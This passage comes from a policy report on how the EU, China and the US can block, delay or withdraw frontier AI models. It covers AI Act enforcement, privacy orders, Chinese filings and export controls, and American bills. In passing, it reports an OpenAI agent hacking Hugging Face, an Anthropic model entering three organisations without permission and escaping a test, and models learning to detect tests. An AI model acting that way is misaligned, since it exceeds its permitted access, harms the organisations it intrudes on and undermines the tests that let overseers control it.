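Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Oddly, the article sets a clearer condition for the milder measure. The Commission can request that a developer reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", while a withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate". The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer, and the Commission can make any commitments the developer offers there binding.

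Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request to restrict or withdraw a model. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to giving misleading answers and to refusing access for an evaluation. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the company its preliminary findings and at least 21 days to respond in writing. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

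A withdrawal would apply to the European market, so a developer could comply by blocking users in the EU. That is much easier than sorting users by nationality, which Anthropic could not do in June.

The procedural rules also contain an untested emergency power, which comes closest to letting the Commission block a launch. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission can order interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available". Besides the risk, it needs only initial evidence of an infringement, but a developer that had met all its duties would have a good defence. A company could also argue that the Commission exceeded its authority, because the Act required it to write rules for evaluations and fining procedures, and a power to ban a product goes well beyond procedure.

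### What the Commission has done since August

The developers' duties began on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. For models already on the market before 2 August 2025, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The EU amended the Act shortly before enforcement began, through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. This caused some confusion about the powers over models, which were not postponed. The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves the articles on systemic risk, evaluations, withdrawal and fines unchanged. It also adds to the AI Office's powers by putting it in charge of most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. For these systems, as distinct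 from the models inside them, the Office can inspect premises and impose daily penalties.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 developers received them, and those with systemic-risk models got extra questions. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that most of the requests went to companies not already in informal contact with the Office.

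The Commission became more forceful after reports that AI agents had broken into outside organisations. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the EU AI Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic. One concerned the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face, and the other concerned an Anthropic model that got into three organisations without permission. The Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient.

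These requests are still the first formal step, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes doubts about how far the powers extend when a model escapes from a test. Much of the Act depends on a company placing a model on the European market, and the Hugging Face incident involved an unreleased model. The Commission's guidelines treat some internal use as placing on the market, such as use that affects the rights of people in the EU. It is unclear whether a security test that goes wrong qualifies, and the guidelines do not bind the courts.

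The Office also has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A small team can send 30 letters but would struggle to examine several frontier models at once.

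### How privacy regulators stopped or delayed AI services

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that has applied since 2018, lets a national regulator limit or ban a company's processing of personal data. A chatbot cannot run without processing what its users type, so a ban on processing their data amounts to a ban on the service.

Italy and Ireland have been the main actors because of how the GDPR divides responsibility among national regulators. A company with a European headquarters deals mainly with the regulator in that country, which for Google and Meta is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. OpenAI had no European establishment in early 2023, and DeepSeek had none in 2025, so any national regulator could act against them, and Italy's, the Garante, was the quickest to do so.

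| Service | Legal ground | Length of the interruption or delay | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Emergency order: poor information for users, no clear legal basis for training on personal data, inaccurate answers, no age checks | Four weeks, to 28 April | New privacy notices, a way to object to training, age checks |
| Google's Bard in the EU, 2023 | No order: Google had not supplied a data protection impact assessment | About a month, to 13 July | More information and controls for users, and a promised report after three months |
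| Meta AI in the EU, 2024–25 | No order: doubts about training on Facebook and Instagram posts without consent | About nine months for the assistant, eleven for the training | A launch without European training data, then clearer notices and an easier objection form |
| DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | Emergency order: inadequate answers about what data it collected, why, and where it stored them | From 30 January, with no end date | No agreed changes followed in 2025 |

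The Garante issued its order against ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, ten days after a fault had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day. In April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order, so OpenAI had a written account of what it had to do, which Anthropic did not have in June 2026. OpenAI added a form through which Europeans could object to the use of their data for training, and asked Italian users to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent. OpenAI said it could not yet correct false statements about people, so the Garante accepted deletion instead. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, stayed available in Italy throughout.

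The Irish regulator obtained its delays through requests. Google had planned to open Bard to Europeans in mid-June 2023, but waited after the regulator said it had not seen the assessment that the GDPR requires for risky processing. In June 2024 the regulator asked Meta to postpone training its models on public posts by European adults. Meta agreed, but said it would not launch Meta AI in Europe for now because without this data it could offer only a "second-rate" assistant. In March 2025 it launched a limited version there, using a model it had not trained on European users' data. Meta began the postponed training in May, after European regulators agreed that a company's "legitimate interest" can sometimes justify such training without consent.

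As with the American request to OpenAI, the companies complied without an order. But the Irish regulator was acting under a published law and had formal power to ban the processing, so Google and Meta could judge what they would risk by refusing.

However, privacy law is a poor tool for controlling dangerous abilities. The three services launched or came back mainly because their companies changed notices, forms and data practices. None of the companies had to show that its model was less capable of harm. A model that writes excellent exploits could pass the same scrutiny if its developer handled personal data properly.

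### What the DeepSeek order left untouched

DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and its app topped the download charts within days. On 28 January the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked what personal data the company collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. By the next day, the app was gone from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called the response completely insufficient and on 30 January ordered the two Chinese companies behind the service to stop processing Italian users' data.

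The order applied to how those two companies handled data. It did not mention the weights, which anyone in Italy could still download from Hugging Face under a licence that allows almost any use. The full model needs expensive servers, but DeepSeek had also published smaller versions that run on a good laptop. Businesses could use R1 without running it themselves, because Microsoft had begun offering it on its cloud the day before the order.

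This was mostly acceptable for the Garante's purpose. A person who runs R1 on a laptop in Milan sends no data to China, which resolves the main privacy complaint but not the question of what personal data DeepSeek used in training. An order meant to keep a dangerous ability out of Italy would have failed immediately, because people there could already run the model on their own computers.

The AI Act would not have been much more effective. Under Article 93 the Commission could order DeepSeek to take down its official files, but other people's copies would remain. The article also applies only to providers. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most people who adapt an open-weight model and upload the result use far less, so the Commission could not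 use Article 93 to make them withdraw their versions.

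## China's checks before launch and its draft export controls

China is the only large jurisdiction that requires companies to pass a check before they open a generative AI service to the public. A developer in Europe can send its report and launch without waiting for approval. China's check mainly covers political and social content, and it applies to services rather than models. On 16 October 2026 the government also proposed export controls that deal more directly with dangerous abilities, though they would still let foreigners use most Chinese models online.

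### Who has to file

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies. Article 17 requires services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and a filing. Officials interpret this broadly enough to include almost any chatbot open to the public.

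A draft from April 2023 said that the filing must come before the launch. The final text does not say this, but regulators have kept to that order in practice. CoinGeek's *China proposes new regulations for generative AI focusing on data security evaluation* also describes a detailed security report that developers must give the authorities before a mainstream launch.

A company offering its own model must make a full filing. A company whose app uses a model that someone else has already filed usually needs only a lighter registration with the local office of the CAC. The CAC counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024 and 611 by 1 November 2025, when it also listed 306 registered apps and functions. The check evidently doesn't keep many companies out of the market permanently.

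### The test and the pass marks

The company does the testing itself or hires a tester, then submits the results with its user terms, data-labelling rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions. Since November 2025, the testing has been based on a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but a company that ignored it would have trouble getting its filing accepted.

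| What the tester examines | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, screened by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

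A service can therefore give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 general questions and still pass. The last test stops a company from passing by refusing every sensitive question. Its questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, which a cautious developer might otherwise block entirely.

The company must draw its general questions from a bank of at least 2,000. It must also check each source of training data and exclude any with more than 5% illegal or harmful content. CoinGeek reports that an earlier version of this rule listed support for terrorism and "undermining national unity and social stability" among the grounds for blacklisting a source.

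### Who decides, and how long it takes

The provincial office of the CAC examines the documents and tests the model with its own questions. If it is satisfied, it passes the application to the national office, which makes the final decision. The Interim Measures set no deadline for that decision, so a company cannot plan its launch around a fixed date as it could with the 30-day American review.

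The best-known early case is Ernie Bot, a chatbot that Baidu presented on 16 March 2023 but could not open to everyone until 31 August, when the first group of services received approval. Regulators were still writing the rules for most of those five and a half months, so the wait is weak evidence of how long a review usually takes. In July 2024 a developer in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that its model had failed the first time without a clear explanation. The company asked its competitors what to change and passed on the second attempt, after a process that took months.

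Politics can also lengthen the wait. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that the CAC was delaying an application by Apple and Alibaba to offer Apple's AI features in China, and that people involved blamed the trade war with the United States. If they were right, the regulator was using a content check as leverage in the trade war, which is easy to do because the check has no deadline.

IAPP's *Notes from the Asia Pacific region* reports that some major Chinese platforms responded to new rules by suspending agents that play human-like characters, pending further review, because the compliance requirements were so extensive.

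### A check on content

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. The first group has the strictest requirements and includes calls to overthrow the state, threats to national unity, terrorism and pornography.

China's emphasis on controlling information predates chatbots. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the country's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media arose from the Communist Party's long-standing concerns about online content. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) also identified information control as a central goal of the draft rules on generative AI.

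None of the numerical tests measures whether a model can find a software flaw and write a working exploit for it. A tester checking for terrorism content might ask for bomb-making instructions, but would learn only whether the service refuses, not what the model could do if someone got around the refusal. A technical document from February 2024, the forerunner of the national standard, did tell providers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malware and biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test or pass mark for these risks. A model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview could therefore pass the Chinese check if its answers about the Communist Party were acceptable.

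In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Zhang goes further and argues that the Interim Measures offer the Chinese public little protection of any kind. She thinks they matter more as a signal of official support that helps the industry coordinate. The growing number of filings fits her view, but the developer in Hangzhou probably felt little of that support.

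### What falls outside the check

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory can therefore train a frontier model, use it internally for months and sell access abroad without filing anything. Ten government agencies issued separate rules for research on 3 April 2026. But these rules build on a system that, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, makes institutions primarily responsible for reviewing their own work.

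Publishing a model's weights doesn't trigger the check either, because a downloadable file is not a service that answers the public's questions. If the developer also runs a public chatbot in China, it has to file the chatbot. Any other company that builds a public chatbot there on those weights must deal with the regulator itself. Someone who downloads the model in Brazil doesn't get the keyword filters and other safeguards that the CAC examined, but the model retains any training to avoid certain topics.

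A broader law could close some of these gaps. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, the national legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has appeared.

### Which models the export controls would cover

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to it, 23 in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power.

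The draft controls would prohibit exports of technology for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists among the prohibited items large models trained on especially sensitive national data, and agents for defence, critical infrastructure and core government work. AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities would need an export licence.

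The thresholds for large models appear in an article by the journalist Rong Zhihui in the magazine Nanfengchuang, 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* ("China's 'AI ban' shakes the world"). A model's core technology is restricted if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or weights;
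- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

A developer can work out the first two before training starts. The third depends on what competitors release, so a model could become restricted, or stop being restricted, without any change to it. All three measure general strength, so a small model that was unusually good at writing exploits could meet none of them. The separate items on malicious code and vulnerabilities might still cover it.

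Separate thresholds apply to agents. One covers planning technology that can break a job into 20 or more steps with at least 80% accuracy and complete at least 90% of those steps. Another covers systems in which 60 or more agents work together, if they are fast and consistent enough.

### What counts as an export

The ministry's spokesman set out the main principle in an interview that 央视新闻 (CCTV News) published as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). An AI company exports technology if restricted technology moves from China to another country. Using a server in China to answer a foreigner's question does not move the technology abroad, so the draft rejects the theory behind the American order against Anthropic. The spokesman's answers imply the following treatment of a restricted model.

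| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access abroad through an API, app, website or online software | Not an export of the model's technology |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Not an export of the model's technology |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | An export, with an automatic licence available |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | An export, with an automatic licence available |
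| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | An export that needs a licence |
| Has already published the weights | Outside the controls |

The spokesman said automatic licences would let companies export practically as soon as they reported, and he gave China's wish to encourage open-source AI as the reason. The state would then know about an open-weight release but would hardly have time to examine the model. Nothing else in either Chinese system would bring a developer into contact with a regulator for publishing weights.

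He mentions only restricted models when he excludes hosted access, so it is less clear how the government would treat an online service built on prohibited technology, such as a tool for generating malware.

Rong applies the thresholds to four Chinese models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but its abilities put it in the top ten. The draft controls would not cover the published versions of Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek because their weights are already public. They would fall most heavily on closed models such as ERNIE 5.0. Baidu could freely sell API access to a bank in Singapore but would need a licence to install the model in the bank's own data centre.

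### Why the government proposed it

The ministry said the controls were partly meant to keep AI that writes and modifies malicious software away from people who might attack critical infrastructure. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says the hacking abilities of models like Mythos had worried Beijing. But the draft does more to stop foreigners from owning Chinese technology than from misusing it, because a foreign attacker who can use a restricted model through an API doesn't need a copy of it.

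Rong's account of the start-up Manus supports that reading. Manus developed a popular AI agent in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities began investigating within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026. Manus abandoned the deal in August. The October rules would alert officials to such a case earlier, because they require a change from Chinese to foreign control of a listed technology to be registered.

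The draft is also milder than what officials had considered. According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported in July that officials had talked with companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. Such a rule would have resembled the American order, and Chinese developers would have lost many of their foreign customers.

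### Registration in the meantime

The announcement's registration requirement applied immediately. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and must also register exports already under way. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. They have to register if they transfer ownership abroad, license the technology for use abroad or come under foreign control. They must tell the Ministry of Commerce who will receive the technology, where, for what purpose and at roughly what price.

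The ministry can also require registration in other cases by sending a notice. The notice could apply to a single company, like an American "is informed" letter, but it would require the company only to register, not to obtain a licence.

DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first leading developers publicly known to have registered. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) describes this as state approval, which is more than the original post claimed. That post, *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, reported on 22 October that the two companies had completed registration and then gone ahead with open-source releases and overseas licensing. They did this within six days of the announcement, which suggests that registration was more a formality than a review. The post's author, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), is a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV and has an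 obvious interest in making the rules look harmless. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quotes the account's assurance that companies can continue commercialising "as usual".

No Chinese developer is known to have opposed the draft publicly. Leading companies had commented on earlier versions in the first half of the year, and two lawyers who took part told Yuyuan Tantian that the ministries had adopted many of their suggestions. The lawyers said companies now mainly wanted clearer instructions on how to comply. The public comment period closed on 15 November. By early December the ministries had not announced a final list, so the licensing rules were still a proposal and only the duty to register was in force.

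## Proposals for a legal power to block a release

Chinese regulators can block a chatbot's public release, and the European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model. No American statute gives officials a power designed for this purpose, so in June 2026 the government used export-control law instead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay asking for such a power two days before the Commerce Department's letter reached the company.

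### Amodei's proposal of June 2026

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He wants rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration. Frontier models would have to pass technical tests and audits, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that did not pass.

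This was a change of position for Amodei, who in 2024 had mixed feelings about a Californian safety bill because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take. He feared that a law written too early would misdirect companies' efforts, as Anthropic's own voluntary policy had. He therefore supported transparency laws first, with binding rules to follow once the dangers were clearer. After Claude Mythos Preview, he wrote that the risks were "clearly here". Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* called legislating in two stages a gamble, because California took almost three years after the launch of ChatGPT to pass even a light transparency law.

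In a framework published with the essay, Anthropic (2026) describes how the power might work. It would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The framework covers four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Each company would regularly engage an independent evaluator with no financial interest in it. The evaluator would see the company's unredacted risk report, have access to its most capable models and publish a review.

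A government agency could then act if it found one of four violations:

- the company had not completed and published the required reports or evaluation;
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the company's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe from the models as deployed, even with their safeguards on.

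The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

Amodei wants protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and the framework includes several. The agency could not act on its own opinion of a model's risk. It might have to ask a court for any remedy, except for temporary measures against an imminent catastrophe, which would lapse unless the court upheld them. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and developers could challenge a remedy in a fast judicial review. Anthropic presents these as options that legislators can combine, and suggests a government could begin with a lighter version.

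The framework is less strict than the comparison with aviation implies. An aircraft maker needs a certificate before airlines can carry passengers in a new design. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer publishes its safety report when it releases the model, and the independent review need not be finished by then. The agency might therefore learn of a danger only after the launch, and a ban on "further" models would apply to the next model rather than the one already released.

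The design also gives evaluators a great deal of influence, because the agency depends on their findings. Anthropic expects some companies to look for the most lenient evaluator. It suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

OpenAI had published its own proposal for a federal framework eight days earlier. The evaluator in that proposal cannot block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

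### Anthropic's requests in November

In his essay of 30 November announcing the delay to Anthropic's next training run, Amodei asks Congress to intervene much earlier in a model's development. According to Constantin, companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using it internally. The essay's other principles are testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and "pacing the frontier".

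Johnson describes two ways of pacing AI development that Amodei would accept. The government could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or it could block the training and release of new models until matching safeguards existed. He prefers the second because it rewards companies for building safer technology. He suggests that a new law could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is warranted.

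Stopping a training run is harder to justify with evidence than stopping a release, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Officials would have to judge the company's security and safeguards, and estimate the new model's abilities from earlier models. The framework's rule that the agency may act only on listed violations would be hard to keep.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. He argues that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic, agrees on both points.

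### Federal and state texts compared

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Their bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that released such a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that handed over everything the department asked for could still release a model that did badly in the tests. The department would have about a year to propose permanent rules to Congress, which would then have to decide what should happen after a bad result.

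California's SB 1047 would have banned developers from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, without needing an official's approval before release, and the state's attorney general could have gone to court if he thought a developer was wrong. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

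A year later Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which has no such ban. It requires large developers to report serious incidents and follow their own published safety frameworks. The second requirement may prevent some releases indirectly. If a company has promised in its framework to hold back any model above a certain level of risk, releasing such a model would break the law unless the company amended the framework first.

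In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

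| Text | What could stop a release | Who decides | Time limit for the decision | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Refusing to take part in federal testing | Department of Energy | None | No special procedure |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer, then a court if the attorney general sues | None | Ordinary courts |
| SB 53 (in force) | Only the developer's own published framework | The developer; the attorney general can seek fines | None | Ordinary courts |
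| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer, then a court if the attorney general sues | None | Ordinary courts |
| RAISE Act as amended | No ban | The attorney general can seek fines | None | Ordinary courts |
| Anthropic's framework | One of four listed violations | An agency, possibly only through a court | None, though lawsuits could be fast-tracked | Fast judicial review |

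"Unreasonable risk" is a familiar idea in American law, where courts often decide after an accident whether somebody took reasonable care. It is less useful to a developer that needs to know before a launch whether the launch is allowed. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has a different weakness, which is that it sets no deadline for the tests. If taking part means finishing them, a short-staffed department could delay a release indefinitely without deciding to block it.

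### The bills of late 2026 and their prospects

The main bipartisan bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July. Its other sponsors include the Republican Scott Franklin and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with the size of the developer, including independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. The sponsors also want uniform national standards instead of differing state laws. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In August, the Democrat Suhas Subramanyam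 responded to the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face by seeking to add rules to the bill on containing models during tests, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The same incident prompted a "kill switch" bill in July that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

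The Ban Superintelligence Act, backed by House Democrats Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders, goes furthest. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that companies would need permits from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work on "advanced" AI. The head of the department would define "advanced" and could change the definition as the technology improved. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years.

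Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, says Trahan plans a bill requiring independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards. President Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats could instead attach AI rules to one of the routine bills Congress must pass every year. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, thinks that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition and that "the probability of legislation is much higher than people anticipate".

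A Quinnipiac poll reported in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) found that 91% of Americans want the country to establish safety guardrails for AI. That figure probably includes many people who would be satisfied with audits. Audits also have Republican sponsors in the House, so a law requiring them looks much more likely in the next two years than a power to refuse a release. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

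### Why supporters want a mandatory power

Supporters argue first that some harm cannot be undone. Anthropic chose its four risks because the damage could be severe and difficult to reverse. Damage from hacking may be the easiest of the four to reverse, since a company can repair a flaw and restore its systems. Amodei thinks biological attacks could be much harder to manage because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. Withdrawing a model would not stop a dangerous virus that someone had already released with its help.

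Opponents can reply that most frontier models are hosted, so a developer can fix or withdraw one within hours. A power to act after release would give much of the protection without delaying every harmless model. Such a power would work well against dangers that emerge gradually, such as a jailbreak that spreads online, but it wouldn't help if the first serious misuse is a catastrophe or if someone steals the weights.

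The second argument is that a legal requirement would make all competitors wait. Without one, a company that waits while its rivals launch loses customers, so each has a reason to release early even if all of them would prefer more time. Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause supports this argument, since the company cited its competitors as a reason.

Critics can point out that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra although no law required it to, and that an American statute would not slow developers abroad. But OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. Nobody knows whether a company would shelve a model that put it a year ahead of its competitors, or whether it would shelve one if it were close to bankruptcy.

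### Objections and replies

Weak tests are the most practical problem. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), Jake Taylor, who established the federal testing centre CAISI, argues that AI's abilities are growing rapidly while the capacity to check them is not. A poor test can block a safe model, or pass a dangerous one and give the public false confidence. Passing dangerous models may become more common as models learn to detect tests.

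Supporters of a blocking power can answer that companies already base their release decisions on the same imperfect tests. A law could at least require an outsider to repeat those tests. It could also require the developer to show that a model is safe enough, so that an inconclusive test would count against release. That would protect the public better, but each of the many gaps in the science today would cause a delay.

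The risk of political abuse is a more serious objection, because better science would not remove it. The R Street Institute warned after the June order that a power used once against a disfavoured company remains available to this administration and every later one. A president with the legal power to block releases could use it against his critics.

However, the government already exercises much of this power without a statute, as Anthropic and OpenAI found in June. A law that listed the permitted grounds and required a judge's agreement would leave officials less room for favouritism than they have now, but only if it were the government's sole means of using this power. If Congress created a fair procedure but left the Commerce Department free to send another private letter, an official with a weak case would send a letter instead.

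Some critics think Amodei's proposal would benefit Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares it to brand-name drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that makers of cheap generics could never enter the market. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licences and are known for their queues. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) replies that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

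Anthropic's thresholds partly address this criticism, since a start-up with $50 million in revenue and a small research budget would be exempt. But that exemption weakens the scheme as a safety measure. DeepSeek's V3, for example, would have fallen well below Anthropic's computing threshold, as it did the EU's. Anthropic admits that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests a threshold based on abilities instead, which would cover more of the dangerous models but also more small companies.

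Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, but denies wanting to ban open-weight models. The test would still be harder for an open model to pass, because its developer cannot rely on filters that users can remove.

A blocking power could also keep useful tools from defenders. The R Street Institute cites a security researcher who called the June shutdown an "own goal" for national defence. A law could reduce this harm by letting the agency restrict a model to vetted users instead of banning it. Choosing those users would bring back the danger of favouritism, so the law would need published criteria for access as well as for release.

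Foreign competition is the objection that matters most to the president. The R Street Institute adds that sudden American shutdowns encourage other countries to build their own models or find other suppliers. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei responds that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage that it can take reasonable precautions.

The harm from a review depends on its length. Epoch AI estimates that closed models lead open-weight ones by six months to a year, so a 30-day review would use up at most about a sixth of that lead. The loss would not grow with each release, because delaying every release by a month leaves the gaps between them unchanged. The 90-day review in the order that Trump abandoned in May could have used up to half of the lead. An open-ended review could use up all of it, and foreign customers would not know when an American model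 would arrive.

### What a lawful procedure would need

Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) said in June that the United States could now stop a frontier model but had not settled who should decide, what evidence should trigger a decision, or how the public would know the decision was justified. Rozenshtein called the Fable 5 order a "standardless export letter" and argued that Congress must set standards and a defined process if the federal government is going to switch models on and off.

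The law would first need a published standard. For example, the standard could let the agency block a model that, with its safeguards on, gives an unskilled person substantially more help with a biological weapon than already available models do. The exact test questions could stay secret, like the NSA's benchmark.

The agency would also have to give written reasons that identify the evidence and explain what the developer could change. Because some of the evidence would be classified or useful to attackers, the developer and the court could see the full reasons, while the public could see a shorter version. Other companies could then learn from the case, which they could not do with GPT-5.6.

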